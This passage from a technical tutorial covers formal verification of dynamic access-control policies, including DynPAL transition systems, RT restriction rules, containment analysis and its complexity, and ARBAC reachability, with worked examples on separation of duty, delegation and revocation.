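                initiated(y, p), ¬initiated(x, p),
                +authorised(x, p)
```

A manager can initiate a payment that nobody has initiated, cancel one that nobody has authorised, and authorise one that somebody else initiated. The policy implements separation of duty, the principle that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive task alone.

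Suppose that Alice and Dan are managers and Alice has initiated cheque 7. In this state, B0, Alice's request `auth(Alice, Cheque7)` fails because of the condition `¬initiated(x, p)`. The following three requests succeed:

| State | Request that leads to it | Facts besides `isMgr(Alice)` and `isMgr(Dan)` |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | (start) | `initiated(Alice, Cheque7)` |
| B1 | `cancel(Alice, Cheque7)` | none |
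| B2 | `init(Dan, Cheque7)` | `initiated(Dan, Cheque7)` |
| B3 | `auth(Alice, Cheque7)` | `initiated(Dan, Cheque7)`, `authorised(Alice, Cheque7)` |

In symbols, B1 = B0 \ {initiated(Alice, Cheque7)}, B2 = B1 ∪ {initiated(Dan, Cheque7)} and B3 = B2 ∪ {authorised(Alice, Cheque7)}. Alice's request to authorise the payment fails in B0 and succeeds in B2, although the policy has not changed.

This sequence is not an attack, because two managers took part. The transition system is small enough to check by hand for a state in which one manager does both jobs. Besides B0 to B3, the only reachable state is one in which Alice initiates and Dan authorises. No action is possible once someone has authorised the payment, so no manager does both jobs in any reachable state.

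The result depends on `cancel` requiring that nobody has authorised the payment. Without this condition, Dan could cancel his initiation in B3 while Alice's authorisation remained. Alice could then initiate the payment herself and would have done both jobs, even though each action would still look reasonable when read alone.

### Appointing people and revoking appointments

Many organisations let members of a role appoint others. Becker's rule for appointing y to role r has the same form as the rule for initiating a payment:

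```
app(x, y, r)   :- canApp(x, y, r), ¬∃z hasApp(z, y, r),
                  +hasApp(x, y, r)

unapp(x, y, r) :- canUnapp(x, y, r), hasApp(z, y, r),
                  −{hasApp(u, y, r) : hasApp(u, y, r)}
```

The organisation defines `canApp` and `canUnapp` separately. The fact `hasApp(x, y, r)` records that x appointed y, and nobody can receive the same appointment twice.

The `unapp` action removes only y's own appointment. If y has appointed others, they keep their roles. To revoke their appointments too, Becker first defines who descends from whom:

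```
hasAppTrans(x, y, r) :- hasApp(x, y, r)
hasAppTrans(x, y, r) :- hasAppTrans(x, z, r), hasApp(z, y, r)

unappTrans(x, y, r)  :- unapp(x, y, r),
                        −{hasApp(u, v, r) : hasAppTrans(y, v, r),

hasApp(u, v, r)}
```

Suppose Alice has appointed Bob and Dan as reviewers, Bob has appointed Carl, and Carl has appointed Eve. Alice now requests `unappTrans(Alice, Bob, Reviewer)`, and `canUnapp` permits it:

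1. The call to `unapp` removes Bob's appointment.
2. The program evaluates the guard. Carl descends from Bob directly, and Eve descends from him through Carl.
3. The program removes Carl's and Eve's appointments together. Only Dan's remains.

The removals in step 3 have to happen together. If the program deleted Carl's appointment first and then looked for Bob's remaining descendants, it would no longer find a link from Bob to Eve, and Eve would stay a reviewer. A bulk removal avoids this because the program evaluates the guard once, before deleting anything.

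DynPAL can express this revocation rule, but Becker's analysis methods do not cover it as written. Under these methods, every derived condition must be reducible to conditions on stored facts in a finite number of substitutions. `hasAppTrans` is defined in terms of itself, so the substitutions never end. An analyst could avoid this by limiting chains to, say, five appointments and defining each length separately.

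Revoking a whole chain is also only one possible policy. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) distinguishes eight schemes. In a local scheme, Bob loses his rights and everyone else keeps theirs, while a global scheme revokes rights recursively down the chain. *ResidualAuth* (2026), which concerns delegation among AI agents, includes a variant that keeps the old delegations in storage but ignores them while no path connects them to the original source of authority. Carl and Eve would then regain their roles as soon as Alice reappointed Bob, whereas under Becker's rule someone would have to reappoint them too. Both variants give the same result immediately after the revocation, so a test that stops there would miss the difference.

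### A separate state for each agent

A single set of facts does not show which agent can see which fact. Interpreted systems add this information. Computer scientists originally developed them to study how the knowledge of communicating processes changes over time, and Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, credit three independent groups with the idea. An interpreted system with agents 1 to n has the following parts:

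- Each agent i has a set of possible local states, Lᵢ. A local state contains the information that the agent can access directly.
- The environment, e, has its own set of states, Lₑ. It holds everything outside the agents, such as a database or a communication channel.
- A global state combines one state of the environment with one local state of each agent, so the set of global states is S = Lₑ × L₁ × … × Lₙ.
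- Each agent has a set of actions, Actᵢ, and a protocol, Pᵢ. The protocol assigns to each local state the actions the agent may choose there. The environment has actions and a protocol too.
- A joint action consists of one action from each agent and one from the environment. "Do nothing" can be one of the actions.
- A transition function τ determines the next global state from the current one and the joint action.
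- A set S₀ contains the possible starting states, and an interpretation function γ determines which basic statements are true in each global state.

Two global states look the same to an agent if its local state is the same in both. This makes it possible to define what an agent knows, which matters when the policy has to keep information secret.

A protocol can use only the agent's local state, so Alice cannot base her choice on a payment she cannot see. A protocol can also express an expectation about how an agent will behave, for example that Alice never delegates to Eve. The model then contains no state that results from such a delegation, even if the system permits it.

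*Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) shows how to build an interpreted system from rules much like Becker's. The environment stores all the facts of the policy. For each fact, every agent's local state records whether the agent may currently read the fact and holds the agent's own copy of its value. Each step updates the copy while the agent has permission. When the agent loses permission, the copy keeps its last value.

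Suppose Alice could read that Dan had initiated cheque 7, but lost permission to read this before Dan cancelled the payment. Her copy still shows the payment as initiated. If she tries to authorise it, the request fails, because the conditions of an action are checked against the environment, not her copy.

In this construction, every agent may attempt any of its actions in any local state, so the protocols encode no trust in any agent's behaviour. Only one agent acts at a time.

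The additional detail makes the model much larger. The payment example with two managers and one cheque has six true-or-false facts, which gives 2⁶ = 64 conceivable states. Adding two entries per fact for each manager brings the total to 6 + 2 × 12 = 30 true-or-false values and more than a billion conceivable states. Far fewer are reachable, but the number of conceivable states doubles with every value added. Lomuscio and Penczek report about 10³⁶ states for a protocol in which eight participants find out whether one of them has paid for dinner without learning who.

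### Which construction to use

The choice depends mainly on why the state changes and what the analyst wants to find out.

| | Policy statements | Facts and actions | Interpreted systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | All current statements | All current facts; the rules stay fixed | A local state for each agent, plus the environment |
| Step | Someone adds or removes a statement | A request succeeds and all its effects take place | All agents and the environment act, possibly by doing nothing |
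| Limits on steps | A fixed list of roles | Conditions on the current facts | Protocols and the transition function |
| Best suited to | Independent organisations that may change their policies | Workflows in which one request affects the next | Questions about what agents can see or how they will behave |

Policy statements are the simplest choice when outsiders may change their roles for any reason. They also allow any number of new principals, and most questions about them can be answered in polynomial time. Facts and actions are necessary for the cheque policy because the order of requests matters. Interpreted systems are worth using only if the question depends on the agents' separate views or choices.

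An analyst can combine the approaches by storing each RT statement as a fact and writing an action that lets HR add a programmer only after a background check. This provides the state-dependent restrictions that Li and colleagues left to future work, but their fast algorithms no longer apply. DynPAL can also express the commands of the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model, so no algorithm can decide every question about which states are reachable when the supply of names is unlimited.

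*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a transition system for AI agents in which states contain the task's progress, the agent's memory and its earlier tool calls, and transitions are the agent's actions. Some verification tools treat the language model as a component that may choose any available action.

### Time, simultaneous requests and lost messages

None of the three constructions includes clock time in its basic form, but a permission that expires after 90 days changes the state without any request. One solution is to use timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks. *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022) surveys several translations of role-based policies into timed automata, including an automatic one that distinguishes roles available for assignment from roles in use. Another solution is to include the time in the state. In *Cross-Interface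 Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the authorisation state contains the current time, the history of earlier effects, and the policy's current version number. The system refreshes the time before it decides on each action.

The version number accounts for changes to the rules themselves, which DynPAL keeps fixed during the analysis. Pucella and Weissman's *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies* gives the example of a university that requires students to complete a minor subject before defending a thesis. The university then moves the requirement forward to the preliminary exam, which every student must pass before the defence. Under either set of rules alone, nobody can graduate without the minor. But a student who takes the exam under the old rules and defends under the new ones never has to complete it. Pucella and Weissman's logic can detect this loophole because it treats a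 policy as a set of permitted transitions and lets the policy change partway through a sequence.

Simultaneous requests cause a more common problem. A DynPAL transition checks the conditions and applies the effects as one step, and Becker relies on database techniques to make a real system do the same. In Peng and Wu's example of a system that does not, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both checks run while the total is still 9, so both transfers go ahead and the total reaches 11. This cannot happen in the transition system, because the second request would fail.

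Peng and Wu measured the effect with many competing requests. Methods that kept each check and its effect together approved 50 operations and refused 206. When the policy engine Cedar made the decisions and separate code applied the effects, an average of about 81 operations went through. Their own system, MasuGate, requires the outcome to match some order in which the requests ran one at a time:

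Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ) if the policy allows request i in state Sᵢ, and Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if it does not.

Here Eᵢ is the effect of the request reqᵢ. An analysis of the transition system applies to the running system only if something enforces this equation. MasuGate does so only for changes that pass through it, so an administrator who edits the database directly can still break the guarantee. Interpreted systems can represent simultaneous actions, but the construction by Koleini and colleagues lets only one agent act at a time.

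Lost and delayed messages matter most for revocation, because an RT server can wrongly admit someone if it misses a withdrawal, but not if it misses a credential. If Alice withdraws Bob's access while the server is offline, the server keeps admitting him. A model with one shared state cannot show this, because every change takes effect everywhere at once. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) studies systems in which each device decides using the information it has. Later information never overturns an earlier decision if the policy only grants permissions, but it can once revocation is possible, so the verification needs an additional condition.

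Interpreted systems can represent such failures by keeping undelivered messages in the environment. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) defines a transmission fault as a difference between the message sent and the message delivered. An agent that crashes during a round sends an arbitrary subset of its messages for that round. The analysis has to cover every possible subset, which makes the state space even larger.

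A developer can also add specific failures to a model of facts and actions. *AID-Guard* (2026), a system that authorises the actions of AI agents, includes crashes and lost responses in its model. A response may be lost before or after the system saves a change, so the agent cannot tell whether repeating the request would carry it out twice. One exhaustive check covered 199 reachable states and 1,375 transitions, with sequences of up to six steps. The check covers one chain of authority and one quota, and *AID-Guard* does not present it as a proof for larger or distributed systems.

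## Declaring who is trusted and what must hold

Who will have access in the future depends on how the company's ten statements change. If the system administrator, SA, might write any statement, Eve could gain access without ever working there. If nobody changes anything, only Alice and Bob will ever have access. An analysis therefore needs the policy, the property to check, and an assumption about which principals will leave their statements unchanged or refrain from using their powers.

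### Restriction rules

Li and colleagues write the assumption as a restriction rule, R = (G, S), where G and S are finite sets of roles:

- Roles in G are growth-restricted: during the analysis, nobody adds a statement that defines one of them.
- Roles in S are shrink-restricted: nobody removes a statement that defines one of them.

Since A alone controls the statements that define A.r, every entry is an assumption about the principal behind the role. If A.r is in G, the analyst trusts A not to open a new way into the role. If A.r is in S, the analyst trusts A not to close an existing one. For the company, Li and colleagues use this pair:

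```
G = { SA.access, SA.manager, SA.delegatedAccess, HR.employee }
S = { SA.access, SA.manager, SA.delegatedAccess, HR.employee, HR.manager }
```

In plain sentences, the nine entries mean:

| Role | Because it is in G | Because it is in S |
|---|---|---|
| SA.access | SA will not create another route to the resource | SA will keep admitting managers, and employees with a delegation |
| SA.manager | SA will not take managers from any source except HR | SA will keep accepting HR's managers |
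| SA.delegatedAccess | SA will not accept delegations from anyone except managers | SA will keep accepting managers' delegations |
| HR.employee | HR will not count anyone as an employee except managers and programmers | HR will keep counting both groups as employees |
| HR.manager | (not in G, so HR may appoint managers) | HR will not remove a manager |

A restricted role can still gain and lose members. HR.employee is in both sets, but it includes HR.programmer, which is in neither, so it gains a member whenever HR hires a programmer. Alice.access is also in neither set, so Alice may delegate to anyone and may withdraw a delegation. Bob can never count on his access, because Alice could withdraw statement 10 even if SA and HR froze all their roles.

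Principals that R does not mention, including those who have not yet appeared, are untrusted, so their roles may gain and lose any statements. Eve.access, for example, may come to contain anyone. While Eve is an outsider this has no effect, because no statement in the policy refers to her roles. But if HR appoints her as a manager, statement 4 adds everyone in Eve.access to SA.delegatedAccess. This default lets a finite declaration cover an unlimited number of principals. It also makes omissions fairly safe, since forgetting to list a trustworthy role only adds reachable states, which may cause a false alarm.

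Other choices of G and S suit other situations. If both sets are empty, the analyst trusts nobody. If G is empty and S contains every role of the policy, the analysis covers a fixed policy that the server has only partly seen. To trust certain principals completely, the analyst puts all their roles into both sets. Roles allow finer distinctions than a list of trusted principals. For example, the analyst trusts HR not to remove managers but makes no assumption about whom it appoints.

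### Trusted users and coalitions

Sometimes it is more convenient to declare a list of trusted people. Li and Tripunitara, in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, define trusted users as those who have the authority to break a security requirement but whom the organisation trusts not to do so. In their example, an organisation has outsourced its human resources work to Carol, who can make anyone a full-time employee. A manager can promote an engineer to project lead, but only if the engineer works full-time. If the analyst lists Carol as trusted, the analysis assumes that she assigns nobody to a role, and a certain part-time engineer can never become a project lead. Without that assumption the engineer can, because the manager can promote her once Carol makes her full-time.

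A coalition declares the opposite: it names the agents who may act, and everyone else does nothing. Koleini (2011), in *Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Access Control Systems*, writes a query as a set of starting facts, a coalition and a goal. A query can also have two goals in succession, each with its own coalition. One of his examples concerns a conference at which Ann and Ben review the same paper and Cleo is the chair:

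- **Start:** Ben has submitted his review and Ann has not. Ann is not an author of the paper.
- **First goal, for Ann alone:** she can read Ben's review and still has not submitted her own.
- **Second goal, for Ann and Cleo together:** Ann's review is in the system.

If the coalitions can reach both goals in this order, the policy is flawed, because reviewers should not see each other's reviews before submitting their own. The analyst can mark a starting fact as already known to the coalition, or as fixed throughout the analysis, much as a restriction rule freezes a role's statements. In this query, Cleo's position as chair has both marks.

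Omissions are more dangerous here than in a restriction rule. If the analyst forgets an accomplice, the model leaves out that person's actions and may miss an attack. A safety analysis should therefore use the largest plausible coalition. It can reach every state that a smaller one can, since the extra members need not act. Becker looks for invariants that hold however many principals collude, such as that authors never review their own papers. To check that a policy lets people do their work, the analyst should instead choose the smallest group that ought to be able to do the task.

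*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) examines which coalitions can bring about a protected action. Its authors work for the company whose system they analyse, and they acknowledge that the result could change if the analyst's inventory omits a power or relationship.

### Whether the coalition must know what it may do

An agent may be allowed to take a step without knowing it. Koleini illustrates this with a faulty password policy:

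```
setTrick(a)   :- ¬permission(a), +trick(a)
changePass(a) :- permission(a) or trick(a), +passChanged(a)
```

A user with permission can change the password directly. A user without it can set `trick` first and then change the password, which defeats the purpose of the permission. The goal is therefore reachable from every starting state, but the right first step depends on whether `permission(a)` is true, so a user who cannot read that fact has to guess.

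RW, a framework by Zhang, Ryan and Guelev that Koleini builds on, distinguishes ordinary strategies from guessing strategies. In an ordinary strategy, agents take only steps they know are permitted because they have read the relevant facts. A guessing strategy does not require this knowledge. *Evaluating Access Control Policies through Model Checking* (2005) uses ordinary strategies to assess whether legitimate users can reach their goals, and guessing strategies to detect intrusions. Koleini's tool, PoliVer, first finds a strategy and then marks each point where the coalition would have to guess.

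Requiring attackers to know, rather than guess, which requests will succeed usually makes a policy look safer than it is. In the password example, a wrong guess leads only to a refusal. If refusals leave the state unchanged, as they do in DynPAL, the user can try the other option. Having to guess is an obstacle only if a wrong attempt has consequences, such as a locked account or an alarm. The requirement makes more sense for legitimate work, since a policy that forces employees to guess what they may do is a poor one even if some lucky sequence of requests succeeds.

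Verification may also require assumptions about things other than principals. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on preventing privilege escalation, makes its main guarantee conditional on five assumptions, some of them about components the system has to rely on. The most contestable, by the paper's own account, is that the system's record of where information came from is accurate.

### Six properties

The other input is the property to be checked. Li and colleagues consider six kinds, which compare sets of principals using ⊇ ("contains all of"). "Possible" means true in some reachable state, and "necessary" means true in every reachable state. The last column gives the result for the company under the restriction rule above.

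| Property | Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple safety | SA.access ⊇ {Eve} is not possible | Eve never has access | fails |
| Simple availability | SA.access ⊇ {Alice} is necessary | Alice always has access | holds |
| Bounded safety | {Alice, Bob} ⊇ SA.access is necessary | Nobody except Alice and Bob ever has access | fails |
| Liveness | ∅ ⊇ SA.access is not possible | Somebody always has access | holds |
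| Mutual exclusion | ∅ ⊇ HR.manager ∩ HR.programmer is necessary | Nobody is ever both a manager and a programmer | fails |
| Containment | HR.employee ⊇ SA.access is necessary | Everyone with access is always an employee | holds |

Liveness holds because Alice always has access, so the role is never empty. Mutual exclusion fails because HR may add Alice to its programmers. Other versions count members, for requirements such as "at most five people are managers".

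Most work on model checking uses "liveness" differently. *Security Property Verification by Transition Model* (Hu, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is that something good eventually happens, such as every access request receiving a decision. By that definition, the liveness in the table is a safety property, because it rules out a bad state in which nobody has access. A restriction rule cannot support the usual kind of liveness, because it permits steps without obliging anyone to take them. For example, the model allows HR to hire Eve but does not ensure that it eventually will.

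Hu also describes the notation that many model checkers accept. AG q means that q holds at every point on every path, and EF q means that some path leads to a state where q holds. "Necessary" therefore corresponds to AG, and "possible" to EF.

### Why a requirement should describe people instead of naming them

Simple safety fails for Eve only because HR could hire her, and a company that knows she is an enemy will presumably not do that. The failure therefore does not reveal a fault in the company's policy. The analyst could make the property hold by also growth-restricting HR.manager and HR.programmer, but the result would then apply only to a company that never hires anyone.

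Li and colleagues call simple safety "quite unnatural" because it needs a list of forbidden people, which no company can complete. Bounded safety instead needs a different list, for which the company would have to know today whom it will hire.

Containment needs neither list. "Everyone with access is an employee" remains the right requirement as people come and go, and it covers strangers whose names nobody has thought of. It also depends on only three of the nine entries in the restriction rule:

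- SA.access must be growth-restricted. Otherwise SA could add SA.access ← Eve.
- SA.manager must be growth-restricted. Otherwise SA could make Eve a manager without HR.
- HR.employee must be shrink-restricted. Otherwise HR could withdraw statement 5, and Alice would have access without counting as an employee.

The list doesn't include growth of HR.employee, although it matters to the company. If HR declared every visitor an employee, the containment would still hold, but it would no longer mean what its author intended. A containment only requires everyone with access to belong to the larger role, so the company still has to trust HR to decide who is an employee.

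The same form can guarantee access. SA.access ⊇ HR.manager means every manager always has access, which is probably what the company wanted when it asked about Alice. An analyst can rewrite any requirement about named people as a containment by adding a fixed role with those people as its members. Li and colleagues keep the simpler forms because a program can check them more efficiently.

### Repeating the analysis before a change

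Putting SA.access into G does not mean that SA may never add a statement to it. Li and colleagues propose a routine that allows such changes under a condition:

1. A security officer writes a restriction rule and a list of questions with their acceptable answers, for example "Is everyone with access always an employee? Yes."
2. The officer runs the analysis and, with the help of the principals concerned, changes the policy until every answer is acceptable. If this is impossible, the requirements contradict each other or depend on something outside the organisation's control, and the officer has to revise them.
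3. Before anyone adds a statement to a role in G or removes one from a role in S, they repeat the analysis on the changed policy. If an answer becomes unacceptable, they do not make the change.

Changes to unrestricted roles need no check, because the analysis has already covered every possible sequence of such changes. HR can therefore hire programmers, and Alice can delegate, without asking anyone.

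Suppose SA wants to let Bob pass access on to others. Adding SA.access ← Bob.access changes a growth-restricted role, so SA repeats the analysis. The containment fails because Bob could add Eve to Bob.access while she is still an outsider. SA then tries SA.delegatedAccess ← Bob.access instead, and the containment holds because statement 2 still requires everyone with a delegation to be an employee.

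The routine can also expose a badly chosen requirement. If HR tries to remove Alice as a manager, the routine blocks the change because the answer to "Does Alice always have access?" would become no. If the question were instead "Does every manager always have access?", HR could remove her.

The organisation therefore trusts SA and HR to run the check and respect its result. Li and colleagues recommend restricting only roles inside the organisation, where software may be able to enforce this. Li and Tripunitara add that a change can affect the declaration as well as the policy. When an officer gives someone new administrative powers, the repeated analysis has to include those powers. The checks must also run one after another. If one administrator makes Bob a purchaser while another makes him an approver, each change may pass when checked against the old policy, even though together they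 break mutual exclusion.

*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* avoids repeating the analysis by looking for properties that still hold after any addition to the policy, assuming that no rule is ever retracted. In the terms used here, G is empty and S contains every role. "Every manager has access" still holds because statements 1 and 3 imply it, but "everyone with access is an employee" may not, because SA could add SA.access ← Eve. Li and colleagues had already noticed this difference: existing statements can guarantee access, but a limit on access usually depends on nobody adding certain new statements. A company that wants such a limit still has to trust someone and repeat the analysis.

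## Checking role membership when others can change their statements

An organisation that repeats the analysis before every change to a restricted role needs each run to be quick. The company has infinitely many reachable states, so a program cannot check them one by one. For most questions, Li and colleagues instead evaluate a single Datalog program, which represents either the smallest or the largest state that the restriction rule allows.

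### The lower bound and the upper bound

Both programs depend on RT being monotonic. Each statement becomes a Datalog clause without "not", so adding statements to a state never removes members from its roles.

The lower bound of a role is the set of principals that belong to it in every reachable state. To compute it, a program deletes every statement that the restriction rule allows anyone to remove, then evaluates the remaining statements. The result is exact. The remaining statements form a reachable state themselves, so a principal missing from the role in that state has no guaranteed membership. Every other reachable state also contains these statements, so any principal they place in the role will always belong to it.

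The upper bound is the set of principals that belong to the role in at least one reachable state. The obvious method is to add every statement that anyone may add, but this would take infinitely many statements, since new principals can always appear. Li and colleagues therefore use one stand-in, written ⊤, for all the principals that the policy does not mention. Their program contains a clause for each existing statement, and two further kinds of clause:

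```
ub(⊤, ?r, ?Z)     every role of the stand-in contains everyone
ub(A, r, ?Z)      the same for each role A.r in the policy that may grow
```

Here `ub(A, r, D)` means that D can become a member of A.r. The first clause covers strangers whose own statements come to count, such as a new manager who may delegate to anyone.

One stand-in is enough because the policy treats all strangers alike. Suppose some added statements bring Eve, a stranger, into a role. An analyst can copy those statements for any other principal, say Zoe, by replacing Eve with Zoe to the right of the arrow. The copies define the same roles as the originals, so the restriction rule allows them too, and the same derivation brings Zoe into the role.

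The upper bound is also exact. Every membership the program derives is attainable, because someone can add the necessary members to the roles that may grow, and no addition blocks another. Conversely, the program derives every attainable membership, because it covers both existing statements and additions to roles that may grow, and any membership in a reachable state comes from these. Evaluating either program takes at most cubic time in the size of the policy.

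These questions are easy to answer, even though Harrison and colleagues' leak question is undecidable. Purdue University's lecture slides on this work, *Security Analysis in Trust Management*, give two reasons. A change is always one of four fixed kinds of statement instead of an arbitrary command, and the restriction rule never depends on the current state.

The restriction rule also avoids a weakness in how the 1976 model handles trusted people, which is to delete reliable subjects from the matrix. Li and colleagues point out that this also disables commands that check a right in a deleted subject's row or column, even if someone unreliable could run them. A system can therefore pass the test and still be unsafe. A restriction rule leaves trusted principals in the model and freezes only their statements.

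### Three answers for the company

For the lower bound, the program deletes statements 8, 9 and 10, because HR may dismiss its programmers and Alice may withdraw her delegation. Of the seven statements that remain, statement 7 makes Alice a manager in HR's list, statement 3 makes her a manager in SA's, and statement 1 gives her access. Nobody else has access, so the lower bound of SA.access contains only Alice. This means that she always keeps her access, but Bob's is not guaranteed.

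The upper bound starts from 25 possible roles, because the policy has five principals and five role names. Four of these roles cannot grow. The other 21, including HR.manager, HR.programmer and Alice.access, contain everyone from the start. Statement 3 then puts everyone into SA.manager, and statement 1 puts them into SA.access. Everyone includes the stand-in, so Eve and any other stranger can gain access. Alice and Bob are therefore not the only people who can ever have access, which also answers the question about the fixed list.

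The derivation also shows that HR can give Eve access by appointing her as a manager, which takes one statement instead of the two in the original story. If HR could not appoint new managers, the original route would still be open. If HR could add neither managers nor programmers, the upper bound would shrink to Alice, Bob and Carl. Access would still not be limited to Alice and Bob, because Alice could delegate to Carl.

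Other questions about membership use the same two programs:

| Question about a role | Program | Answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Is D always a member? | lower bound | D is in the bound |
| Can the role ever be empty? | lower bound | the bound is empty |
| Can D ever be a member? | upper bound | D or the stand-in is in the bound |
| Do all members always come from a fixed list? | upper bound | everyone in the bound is on the list |

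To check that nobody can ever hold two roles at once, the analyst adds a frozen role defined as their intersection and tests whether its upper bound is empty.

### Why containment is harder

The two bounds cannot establish the fourth answer, that everyone with access is always an employee. The upper bound of SA.access contains everyone, while the lower bound of HR.employee contains only Alice, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the containment fails. Comparing the two upper bounds does not settle the question either, because Eve's presence in both does not show whether she could have access in a state where she is not an employee. Adding a statement can break a containment by enlarging the contained role or restore it by enlarging the containing role, so neither extreme state is the worst case.

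For the company, the three restrictions required for this containment allow a short argument by cases. Everyone with access gets it through statement 1 or statement 2. Statement 2 gives access only to employees. Statements 1 and 3 together give access only to HR's managers, and statement 5 makes them employees.

A program that reasons in this way has to cope with circular definitions. Li and colleagues give an example with four statements, none of which anyone may change:

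```
A.r  ← B.r1        A.r ← D
B.r1 ← A.r         X.u ← D
```

All three roles contain exactly D, so X.u contains A.r. A program cannot derive this from the sources of A.r, because it would first have to show that X.u contains B.r1, which itself depends on showing that X.u contains A.r.

Li and colleagues' program instead tries to derive that X.u does *not* contain A.r. To do this, it must find a witness, which is a principal that can be in A.r without being in X.u. If it finds none, the containment holds. In the example, D is not a witness because X.u always includes D, and the circular pair adds no other principals.

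This method settles every containment in polynomial time if the policy has only simple member and simple inclusion statements. The other two kinds of statement raise the cost:

| Statements in the policy | Complexity of containment |
|---|---|
| Simple member and simple inclusion | polynomial |
| The same plus intersection | coNP-complete |
| The same plus linking | PSPACE-complete |
| All four kinds | decidable in coNEXP, and at least as hard as PSPACE |

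**Intersection** gives roles the power of logical formulas. An intersection works as "and", and two statements that define the same role work as "or". Take these three statements, where A.p and A.q may gain any members:

```
A.c ← A.p          A.c ← A.q          A.d ← A.p ∩ A.q
```

Checking whether A.d contains A.c means checking whether "p or q" implies "p and q". It does not, since a state with Eve in A.p but not in A.q is a counterexample. Larger policies can encode any formula of this kind, and checking whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete. For coNP-complete problems, every "no" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, in this case a counterexample state with a single new principal, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

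**Linking** creates chains of delegation whose length has no limit. Suppose Alice accepts her friends' friends as her own:

```
Alice.friend ← Alice.friend.friend
```

Someone can become Alice's friend through Alice herself, through a friend, through a friend of a friend, and so on. Li and colleagues write each such route as a string: "Alice friend", "Alice friend friend", "Alice friend friend friend". If nobody may remove statements, one role contains another exactly when every route into the second is also a route into the first. The set of routes may be infinite, but it can be described by a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. These automata are nondeterministic, meaning they may have several possible moves at once, and comparing the sets of strings that two of them accept is PSPACE-complete. If statements can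 also be removed, the program repeats the comparison for each set of statements that might remain, which takes more time but still only polynomial memory.

Much of the difficulty comes from growth. If none of the policy's roles may gain statements, containment with linking is only coNP-complete.

With all four kinds of statement, a counterexample may need many new principals. Li and colleagues show that two new principals who belong to the same relevant roles can be merged into one. With k relevant roles, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of memberships, so whenever the containment fails, there is a counterexample of at most exponential size. The problem is therefore decidable, although an exhaustive search could take double-exponential time. Li and colleagues left its exact complexity open.

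The company's policy uses all four kinds and so belongs to the hardest class, yet the argument above was short. The classes are based on the hardest policies in each, and many real policies may be much easier to check. Li and colleagues suggest combining two fast methods, one that never wrongly confirms a containment and another that never wrongly rejects it. When the two agree, the answer is certain. *Formal Verification Of Security Properties In Trust Management Policy* (2014) instead shrinks the problem and passes it to a model checker. This makes it possible to check some cases that are intractable in general, and when a requirement fails, the tools also explain how and why.

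### Rules for administrators

Inside a single organisation, whether someone may join a role often depends on the roles they already have. A restriction rule cannot express such a condition, but administrative role-based access control (ARBAC) can. A state records which users are in which roles, and two kinds of rule determine how it may change:

- `can_assign(a, c, r)`: a member of the administrative role a may put a user into role r if the user's current roles satisfy the condition c. The condition lists roles the user must have and roles the user must not have.
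- `can_revoke(a, r)`: a member of a may remove any user from r, without further conditions.

The names of these roles don't include an owner, because the rules determine who controls each role. The basic question is whether a given user can ever enter a given role.

Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues (2013), in *MOHAWK*, use a small company policy as their example. It includes these rules:

```
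can_assign(Admin, Acct and not Audit, Finance)
can_assign(Admin, Finance, BudgetCommittee)
can_assign(Admin, true, Audit)
can_revoke(Admin, Audit)
```

Alice is an administrator, and Bob works in both accounting and auditing. The first rule should keep auditors out of the finance role. But Alice can bring Bob onto the budget committee in three steps:

1. She removes him from Audit.
2. She assigns him to Finance, since he is in Acct and no longer in Audit.
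3. She assigns him to BudgetCommittee.

She can then make him an auditor again, because the rule for Audit has no conditions. Bob ends up auditing a department he belongs to. The condition "not Audit" applies only when the role is assigned, so it does not prevent him from holding both roles later.

Jayaraman and colleagues did not intend this policy to let Bob onto the committee. To demonstrate their tool, they planted an error that lets him in after two steps, changing "not Audit" to "Audit". But the original rules already let him in after three. Even specialists can miss such a sequence in a policy with seven roles and nine rules.

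Analysis can also show whose cooperation a change requires. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues describe a bank with separate administrators for employees, loan officers and cashiers. Nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier. To turn a cashier into a loan officer, the cashier administrator first removes the cashier role. This also removes the person's employee status, which came only from that role, so the employee administrator must restore it before the loan officer administrator can assign the new role. If the analyst trusts the loan officer administrator to do nothing, a loan officer cannot become a cashier, because nobody else can remove the loan officer role.

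### What makes these rules hard to analyse

Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, proved that deciding whether a user can reach a role is PSPACE-complete. Jha and colleagues obtained the same result and examined which features are responsible. The main ones are conditions with "not" and the ability to revoke:

| Rules | Complexity |
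|---|---|
| No "not" in conditions, revocation allowed | polynomial |
| "Not" in conditions, no revocation | NP-complete |
| Both | PSPACE-complete |

If the rules don't use "not", holding an extra role never prevents a user from gaining another. A program can therefore assign the user to every role the rules allow, repeat until nothing changes, and check whether the target role is among them. The upper bound in RT uses the same idea, and Li and Tripunitara translate restricted role rules into RT statements to analyse them. Jha and colleagues found that the administrative scheme in Oracle's database, a practical system, is one of the polynomial cases.

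When rules can use "not" but roles cannot be revoked, the order of assignments matters, because taking one role too early may permanently bar a user from another. Each role can be assigned only once, so any attack is short and easy to check. This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short, easily checked proof.

The hardest policies contain mixed roles, which some conditions require and others forbid. Suppose the target requires roles X and Y, where X is open only to auditors and Y only to people who are not auditors. The user has to become an auditor, take X, stop being an auditor, then take Y. A long policy can force a user to enter and leave the same role many times, so a program may have to consider every combination of the mixed roles. A revocable role that conditions only forbid is much simpler, because the user can leave it once and never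 return. Jayaraman and colleagues cite a proof that the analysis remains manageable when there are few mixed roles, even if there are many others.

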